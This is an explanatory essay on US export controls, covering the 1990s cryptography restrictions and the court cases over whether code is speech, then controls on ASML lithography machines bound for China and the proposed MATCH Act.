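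In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the ITAR were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The rules stayed in place, but a federal appeals court read their provisions on technical data narrowly that year in a case involving Edler Industries. Richey notes that the State Department adopted the court's reading in 1984.

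### Voluntary review of research papers

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried to reach an agreement with researchers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, assembled a study group, which in 1981 recommended a trial in which authors would voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but authors could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought restraints were unnecessary and would harm research.

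Some researchers did submit their work, but the arrangement could fail if anyone with a copy disagreed and released it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, and the company agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### The 40-bit limit

By the early 1990s, American software companies wanted to include encryption in products they sold worldwide. In 1992 officials agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software that used either of two named ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, for example, made one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

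A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could test about 90 billion DES keys a second. The table shows how long a search at that speed would take.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
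|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, or about 72,000 trillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search. The EFF's machine found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, after about a quarter of the search. At the same speed, searching all possible 128-bit keys would take almost nine billion times the present age of the universe, so a machine a thousand times faster would not help much.

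Officials had limited exports to 40-bit keys, which an intelligence agency could break routinely, but within three years a single academic could break them without special equipment. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 computers he could reach from his laboratory.

### Philip Zimmermann and PGP

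In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

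Phil Zimmermann's supporters found a legal way to export his encryption program, PGP. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code, the program text that people can read, as a book, which the publisher could ship abroad freely. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version, spent many hours proofreading the scanned text, and rebuilt the program from it.

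### From the munitions list to liberalisation

In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The study committee concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm to intelligence gathering and law enforcement. It recommended relaxing export restrictions gradually, starting with products that used 56-bit DES, but not abolishing them. The committee's support for relaxation is stronger evidence than the software industry's complaints, because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and had heard the government's case in classified briefings.

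President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department that November. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for investigators with legal authority to obtain a user's key. But Fletcher points out that encryption did not receive the usual dual-use software exceptions for publicly available programs, fundamental research and products already available from foreign suppliers.

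The United States also wanted other countries to restrict encryption. In December 1998 the Wassenaar members adopted a note on cryptography that exempted from export controls all products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This tightened the rules for some European countries, because Wassenaar had previously exempted mass-market software of any strength. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

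On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department removed most of the remaining barriers. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to most private buyers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code publicly if they emailed officials a copy or its web address. Software companies had lobbied for the change for years, bills in Congress would have forced it, and the government risked losing in court.

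### Is code speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Three men used it to challenge the encryption rules, and their combined argument had five steps:

1. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so it is speech.
2. It remains speech even though a computer can also carry out its instructions.
3. A rule that requires a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.
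4. Such a rule can survive only if it sets clear limits on officials' discretion and gives the author a quick decision and access to a court.
5. The encryption rules did neither.

Philip Karn, an engineer, made the narrowest challenge. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, whose final part contains source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. He then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

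Richey dismissed Karn's case in March 1996. He held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list. On the constitutional claim, he assumed without deciding that the code was speech, but he did not accept that this made the rule an unlawful restraint. He found that officials were restricting the disk for what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so he applied a more lenient test from a 1968 case about a man who had burned his draft card. Under this test, a restriction must serve an important government interest and limit speech no more than necessary.

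Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the internet or by typing it in from the book. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not judge. He also considered it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, since Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. Richey's reasoning greatly weakened the test, because a judge who will not ask whether a restriction achieves anything can hardly tell whether it is broader than necessary.

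Karn appealed, but the Commerce Department took over regulation of encryption exports before the appeals court could rule on his arguments. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court because of that change (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997).

### Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. He thought this distinction absurd and wrote a program, Snuffle, that could turn such a function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it, or his instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department decided that the paper was exempt.

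Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein under the State Department's rules and again under the Commerce Department's. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that her August 1997 order also protected anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but she suspended it while the government appealed.

In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as economists use graphs. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of direct functionality" removes all protection. She observed that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not allow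 officials to license speech.

The licensing procedure then failed steps four and five. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day limit on decisions no longer applied once they referred an application to the President, and the applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal. These objections concerned the procedure, so a rule with firm deadlines, clear criteria and court review might have survived.

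Fletcher also kept the ruling narrow. She did not extend it to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, or hold that all software is expressive. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, one of the few grounds on which American courts may allow a prior restraint.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought that most people who received encryption code simply wanted to use it, so exporting it was more like supplying a tool than making a speech. In his view, Bernstein could have challenged how officials applied the rules to his own work, but not the whole system. Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, took nearly the opposite position in his article *Publishing Software as a Speech Act*. According to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), a reply to the article, Tien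 argued that courts should presume that the First Amendment covers every act of speech.

### Junger and the need for proof

Junger wanted to post his encryption programs on his course website. Officials ruled that four of the five needed a licence. They let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said an electronic copy of the book would need a licence if it contained controlled software. A trial judge rejected his challenge, reasoning that encryption code was mainly functional.

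The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code and that courts should consider what the code does when they decide how far the government may restrict it.

Martin's opinion set a standard that was harder for the government to meet than Richey's. He wrote that national security could outweigh free speech, but that the government had to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Under that standard, Karn's evidence that the code was already available abroad would have mattered a great deal. Martin did not decide whether the export rules met the standard. The Commerce Department had just rewritten them, so he sent the case back for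 the trial judge to consider the new version.

### Why the Supreme Court never ruled

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its Bernstein opinion within five months, when Chief Judge Procter Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the government issued its looser rules in January 2000 and the case returned to Judge Patel.

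Karn let the court dismiss his case after the same change. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote that he had got everything he wanted in practice, though winning would have been more satisfying.

Bernstein continued his lawsuit because the new rules still placed conditions on researchers. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer promised that the government would not enforce several of them. For example, researchers working together at a conference would not have to email officials each time they changed an algorithm. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), Judge Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government threatened to enforce the rules against him.

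A law blog's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of softening its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. In a comment carried by LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, Junger made a similar complaint about promises not to enforce the law as written. The sequence of events fits their account, but the government also had commercial reasons to relax the rules in 2000. Whatever the motive, the changes kept any live dispute from reaching the Supreme Court. The ruling in Junger's appeal remains a precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. It establishes that source code is speech, but not that requiring a licence to export it is unlawful.

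### The exclusion for published information

Most technical knowledge does not raise this problem, because American export rules do not cover public information. Under the EAR, information counts as published once anyone can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted limits on doing so. A chip engineer can therefore publish a new manufacturing method in a journal that is read in Beijing, but may need a licence to explain an unpublished one to a Chinese customer.

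The ITAR contain a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain". Karn tried to use it for his disk, since anyone could buy the book. The government answered that the exclusion covered only technical data, and that encryption software was listed separately as an article. The State Department has also maintained that a person may need its approval before making technical data public for the first time, so an author cannot always escape the rule by publishing.

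The rule for encryption software is now close to the general rule. Since 2021, people who publicly post encryption source code have not had to notify US officials unless it uses non-standard cryptography, such as a secret cipher that no standards body has adopted.

### Defense Distributed's gun files

The exclusion is hardest to apply when people can use a published file to make a weapon. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in a few days. The State Department then told the company to remove them while it decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR.

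Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The following year the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction during the case, partly because nobody could recall the files once they were online. The government settled in June 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement. In 2020 the administration moved many civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's list and wrote a special rule for the files. Published information is normally excluded from the controls, but under this rule a file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun, or its frame or receiver, can still need a licence even if it is on a public website.

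The main court fight now concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company distributed many kinds of file, from plain text about gun laws to models ready for a printer, and its complaint did not explain which were expressive. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing facts.

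The gun-control group Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as a substantive victory, while the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to technicalities. The company lost because of what its complaint left out, but the court also set a standard that future publishers will have to meet. Bernstein would probably have met it, since he had given the court statements from cryptographers about how they read and discuss code. A printer-ready gun file is harder to defend, because most people who download it send it straight to a machine.

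Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without further evidence that the code is expressive. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A ruling would be the Court's first on this question, which the encryption cases left open.

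### Did the encryption restrictions work?

One test of export controls is whether foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in late 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers that American companies could not freely export. In a new survey published in 2016, Schneier, whose book was at issue in Karn's case, and two colleagues found 865 products worldwide, 546 of them from outside the United States.

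These surveys show that a determined buyer had alternatives, but not how many people used them. Most people rely on whatever encryption comes with their browser or operating system, and in the 1990s American companies supplied most of those products. Weak encryption in an American browser could therefore leave much foreign traffic readable, even while a Finnish or German company sold stronger encryption.

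The strongest part of the government's case is officials' claim that the restrictions gave them years of intelligence access they would otherwise have lost. The claim is plausible, since strong encryption did not become the default for most internet traffic until well after 2000, but the records that could prove it are classified. The benefit is also hard to measure because intelligence agencies gained some access in ways that did not depend on export limits. The CIA and West German intelligence, for example, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to many governments.

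The clearest evidence of harm from the export controls came fifteen years after they were liberalised. Web servers and browsers of the 1990s had to support both strong encryption and the weaker export versions, and many servers kept the export versions after they were no longer needed. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could alter a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, which was weak because RSA keys must be much longer than DES keys to give the same security, and a faulty browser would accept it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours, using around $100 of rented computing, and read the traffic. More than a third of secure websites with valid certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's public site.

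Two months later, another group described Logjam, a similar attack on the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after about a week of preparation an attacker could break each connection in around a minute.

Careless programming and poor maintenance contributed to both flaws. But the weak encryption options existed only because export rules had required them. By 2015, these options endangered Americans as much as the foreigners whose communications the rules had been meant to keep readable.

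### What is still restricted

The United States and the other Wassenaar members still include encryption on their dual-use lists, and the basic threshold for common ciphers is 56 bits. Almost every phone uses stronger encryption than that, but broad exceptions let companies sell ordinary products without individual licences. Some products need a technical review or regular sales reports. American companies may need a licence to sell specialised items, such as code-breaking tools or equipment for large networks, to many foreign governments. Sales to embargoed countries remain restricted, and encryption built for military or intelligence systems is still on the munitions list.

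In 2013 the Wassenaar members added to their export control list tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", which breaks into computers. Security researchers protested that the entry could stop them from reporting flaws to colleagues in other countries. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks.

### Withholding discoveries in 2026

In a new case of voluntary withholding, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint Statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on Recent Advances in Cryptography*). They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer American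 standards designed to resist quantum computers. In the same statement, both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to the news outlet The Record's *UK Cyber Agency Confirms New Encryption Threat* (2026).

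This resembles the voluntary review of 1981, because private researchers consulted the government about unpublished work and limited what they disclosed. But the NSA then worried that researchers would publish ciphers it could not break, whereas the new findings could help people break ciphers already in use. The case for delay is stronger now, because publishing the methods at once could help attackers before users had time to switch to other algorithms.

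Delay also has drawbacks, because outside cryptographers cannot check the findings or tell users which systems to replace first. The government that received the warning also runs an agency that could use the weaknesses to read foreign communications. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so others may well do the same. Withheld work can also become public anyway, as Merkle's paper did after Xerox had agreed to hold it back.

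Withholding the methods also affects how export law treats them. If the companies published them in a paper, the EAR would generally not apply, because it excludes published information. While the methods remain secret, explaining them to a foreign customer or colleague could in some cases require a licence.

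## Lithography machines and goods made in another country

The most important machines for lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuits onto silicon, come from ASML, a private Dutch company whose main competitors are Japanese. The United States therefore lacks the kind of control it had in the 1990s, when it could weaken much of the world's encryption because American companies wrote most of the browsers. To keep lithography machines out of China, American officials have to persuade allied governments to restrict exports, or apply American law to goods that never enter the United States.

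### What a lithography machine does

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface or add material, and the factory then coats the wafer again for the next layer. A modern chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

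The smallest detail a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest detail = k × wavelength of the light / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus on the wafer, and k depends on the rest of the process. The Wassenaar control list uses a k of 0.35.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus light with lenses. The most advanced type, the immersion machine, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It keeps a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Almost every material absorbs this light, so EUV machines need mirrors instead of lenses. Their usual numerical aperture is 0.33. The formula gives:

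immersion: 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 14 nanometres

A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. It might print every second line of a dense pattern, then the lines in between. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of defects. The exposures also have to line up to within a few nanometres. Regulators later used this accuracy, called overlay, to decide which immersion machines to restrict.

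Chipmakers also name their manufacturing generations in nanometres, but these names, such as "7-nanometre", no longer give the size of anything on the chip.

### Why ASML matters

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines and, according to AEI, accounts for 90 per cent of shipments of immersion machines. An EUV machine costs between $150 million and $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts. ASML buys the optics from Zeiss in Germany and gets light sources from Cymer, a Californian company it took over in 2013. A competitor would have to reproduce this network of suppliers as well as the machine.

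ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025 and had revenue of €32.7 billion, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and in China, ASML's engineers often do this work. A government that can restrict servicing therefore keeps some influence over machines ASML sold years ago.

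### American parts in a Dutch machine

American law can apply to a foreign product if it contains enough controlled American content. The threshold is usually 25 per cent of the product's value, and lawyers call this the de minimis rule.

The share of a machine that counts as American depends on where the machine is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count an American part only if sending it to the final destination would require a licence or a licence exception, and they exclude parts that qualify for one of those exceptions.

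Imagine a Dutch immersion machine that sells for $60 million and contains American parts worth $18 million. The light source accounts for $9 million and would need a US licence for China. The other $9 million consists of pumps, cables and ordinary electronics that would not. The controlled share for a sale to China is:

9 / 60 = 15 per cent

This is below 25 per cent, so the de minimis rule leaves the sale to the Dutch government. If American officials later put the pumps, cables and electronics on the control list for China as well, the share becomes:

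18 / 60 = 30 per cent

The machine now comes under American rules, although its maker has changed nothing. For sales to Iran, the limit on American content is 10 per cent and almost any American part counts, so the machine would have exceeded it from the start. An exporter whose machine exceeds the limit must still check whether the sale needs a licence.

A manufacturer can respond to American export controls by buying fewer American parts, but officials have closed off that option for some chipmaking tools by setting the permitted share at zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets this limit for certain older immersion machines that will make advanced chips, unless the country the machine comes from has put it on its own export control list. For a longer list of tools bound for China and other countries under an American arms embargo,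 a single American chip inside the tool can be enough for American controls to apply.

### Products of American technology

US export rules can apply to a machine with no American parts because of how it was made. The foreign direct product rule covers some foreign goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers some goods made in a factory if the factory or its essential equipment is a product of that technology. For example, the rule can cover a Taiwanese chip etched with American tools. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

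The rule now has eleven variants, according to the consultancy Timewell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two for chipmaking equipment. One covers specified tools going to China and other embargoed countries, and the other covers a wider range of tools for certain Chinese companies on the Entity List.

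Under these variants, a chip inside the tool can trigger the rule if it was made with American equipment. Nearly every chip factory has some, so CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of export laws by a Washington research centre, concludes that effectively all chips in the world count. In the imaginary case above, the manufacturer could replace every American part with a German one and the rule would still apply, because the machine's control boards would contain chips.

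The United States exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own restrictions. South Korea had not, so its toolmakers came under the new rules, though CSIS notes that the country could get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. An ally can therefore either restrict its own companies or have the United States restrict them.

A Dutch court would not enforce an American export rule against ASML. But the United States could cut the company off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. The threat is serious because ASML depends on American suppliers and customers and has a large American workforce.

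### American engineers abroad

The United States can also restrict what Americans do, even when all the goods involved are foreign. In October 2022 BIS told American citizens, residents and companies that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. It relied on an existing power to restrict help with weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chipmaking "could involve 'support' for" such weapons.

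ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. Dutch engineers could still repair the same machines, because neither the Netherlands nor Japan treats ordinary chip production as weapons work. The rule therefore caused more trouble for companies that employed many Americans than for Chinese factories that could use other engineers.

### Trying to keep China two generations behind

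American officials restricted chipmaking equipment long before these rules. In the 1990s they used export licensing to try to keep Chinese factories at least two generations behind the world's best. GAO reported in April 2002 that China had narrowed the gap from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. China's advanced plants were less than one generation behind the commercial state of the art.

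The main reason was that other countries did not share the policy. After CoCom closed, the United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, so American refusals sent Chinese buyers to European and Japanese suppliers. In a 2008 follow-up report, GAO found that China's factories had continued to advance since 2002 but were still one generation behind the leading ones, which had also advanced.

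### From the EUV licence to the rules of 2023

The Netherlands could restrict EUV machines without a new law because the Wassenaar list already included lithography machines that use wavelengths shorter than 193 nanometres. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send one to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale. The licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. ASML has not sent an EUV machine to China since.

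Immersion machines were harder to restrict. The Wassenaar list covered machines using 193-nanometre light only if they could print details of 45 nanometres or less. By the list's formula, the best immersion machines could print details no smaller than 50 nanometres, so the list did not cover them. The limit did not account for multi-patterning, which SMIC used to make 7-nanometre chips for sale in 2022.

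In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese factories. American companies could then lose orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so American officials pressed both governments to adopt similar restrictions. CSIS quotes an American official who admitted that the restrictions would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". China pressed against such restrictions, and its ambassador in The Hague warned that China "won't just swallow this".

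The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal understanding in Washington in January 2023 and never published it. In July, Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models. At the end of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's export licence for two of those models.

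### The change over older immersion machines in 2024

American officials thought the Dutch limit was too narrow. ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lined up exposures less precisely but were still accurate enough for multi-patterning. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended American rules to these machines if they were for advanced Chinese factories. The rules covered machines with any American content, unless the country exporting them had put them on its own control list.

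For about a year, ASML needed the US government's permission to ship two models of lithography machine from the Netherlands, where it built them. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its national export control list, and ASML began applying to it instead. The Netherlands regained the power to decide on these exports, but only by adopting a restriction that the United States had already imposed. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended the list to some measuring and inspection equipment.

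### What Dutch, European and Japanese law allow

The Wassenaar members could not have agreed on these restrictions, because Russia can block any change to the list. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. Like-minded governments have instead coordinated additions to their own lists, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one".

Article 9 of EU Regulation 2021/821 lets a member state restrict exports of items that are not on the EU's common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands cited this article for the 2023 rule. A national list binds only that country's exporters, but Article 10 lets another member state require a licence for an item on the list if it tells the exporter that the intended use raises concerns. Items on the common list, such as the chipmaking equipment added in November 2025,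 need a licence in all 27 member states.

Japan used its 1949 trade act to restrict exports of the 23 types of equipment. It did not adopt the American presumption of denial for them, so a Japanese company might get approval for an export that an American competitor would probably be refused.

The table compares these powers with American ones, mainly as CSIS describes them.

| | Netherlands and EU | Japan | United States |
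|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for listing machines outside Wassenaar | Article 9 for national lists; common EU list by agreement | 1949 trade act | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Chipmaking rules aimed at China as a whole | No | No | Yes |
| Reach over goods made abroad | No equivalent rule | No equivalent rule | De minimis and foreign direct product rules |
| Restrictions on named buyers | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Entity List, for broader reasons |
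| Restrictions on citizens' services | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Also advanced chip production in China |

If a country's export controls don't cover goods made abroad, a company can avoid them by moving its factory. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send South Korea three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Some Japanese producers made the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea instead.

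CSIS nevertheless argues that weak laws only partly explain the gap between American and allied restrictions. The Netherlands and Japan restricted the machines in 2023 with powers they already had, so they could have acted earlier. They may have been unconvinced of the need, or American diplomacy may have been poor. Any single government also has good reason for some hesitation. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, observes that no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market while others go on selling.

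### What China bought before the rules took effect

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, several months before the rules took effect, and Chinese companies used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. Their imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. These totals include many kinds of tools, so they do not show how many lithography machines were imported.

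AEI reports that Chinese customers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. The company shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide that year, so about 90 went to China, for roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. ASML's total sales to China were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue. By 2026 China's share of revenue had fallen to about a fifth.

Most of these sales were legal, and many of the buyers make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The same machine can also print advanced chips, so an exporter often has to rely on what the customer says it will produce.

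### What Chinese factories make with older machines

Multi-patterning is expensive. AEI estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips it produces work. It also estimates that China has only 1 to 2 per cent of the advanced chipmaking capacity of the United States and its partners. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but most contained silicon that TSMC had made before the restrictions stopped the supply.

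AEI expects that in 2026 China's several hundred immersion machines will be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies (individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that Huawei wants. AEI supports this forecast with a rough calculation. A typical machine can process 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stops. Multi-patterning takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as EUV, but the 90 machines that China bought in 2024 could still process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year.

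That result is a theoretical maximum, because the calculation assumes that all 90 machines make advanced chips, that they never stop for maintenance, and that factories have enough of the many other tools they need. If China could process several million of these wafers, its output should be far above 1 or 2 per cent of the American-led total.

The calculation also suggests that low yields, memory chips and packaging are more likely to limit Huawei's production than the number of machines. A wafer has room for about 80 large AI dies. At a 20 per cent yield, 16 of them work, so Huawei would need about 100,000 wafers to get 1.6 million working dies. Even if each wafer took 80 immersion exposures, the total would be 8 million exposures a year. Four machines could handle that in theory, though in practice it would take perhaps a dozen.

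A ban on new sales would therefore do little to reduce Huawei's output in 2026, although it could limit later expansion. A ban on servicing could have a quicker effect because it would apply to machines Chinese factories already own. AEI recommends both bans. It also wants officials to restrict machines based on their capabilities, including overlay, regardless of the buyer's declared use.

### The MATCH Act

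American legislators took up both ideas in April 2026. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to adopt restrictions like American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. CNAS notes that a national security waiver could allow more time for talks.

The original bill banned sales of immersion machines anywhere in China and set special restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Legislators soon dropped a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve patterns at very low temperatures. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate also requires a licence to service equipment at the listed Chinese plants and sets a policy of refusing such licences.

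Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that existing rules penalise American companies without depriving China of equipment. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), published by the Vandenberg Coalition, which campaigns for the bill, says that American toolmakers cannot sell directly to China while Dutch and Japanese competitors can sell and service machines that contain American technology. This overstates the difference, because the Netherlands and Japan have had restrictions since 2023 and American companies can still make some sales. The complaint about servicing is fair, however, because Chinese factories can get help from the Dutch that American engineers would need a licence to give.

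ASML objects that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking machines, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to use an inferior local machine while they can buy a Dutch one, and SMIC is already testing a Chinese immersion machine. But China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2014 and would presumably continue even if ASML could sell it every machine it makes.

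The commercial loss is uncertain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The investment research firm Morningstar put the figure at €5 billion to €7 billion, but added that ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers because its machines are in short supply.

Dutch ministers have objected to the bill's reach as well as its cost. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary, saying that rules and agreements were already in place. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation,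 according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

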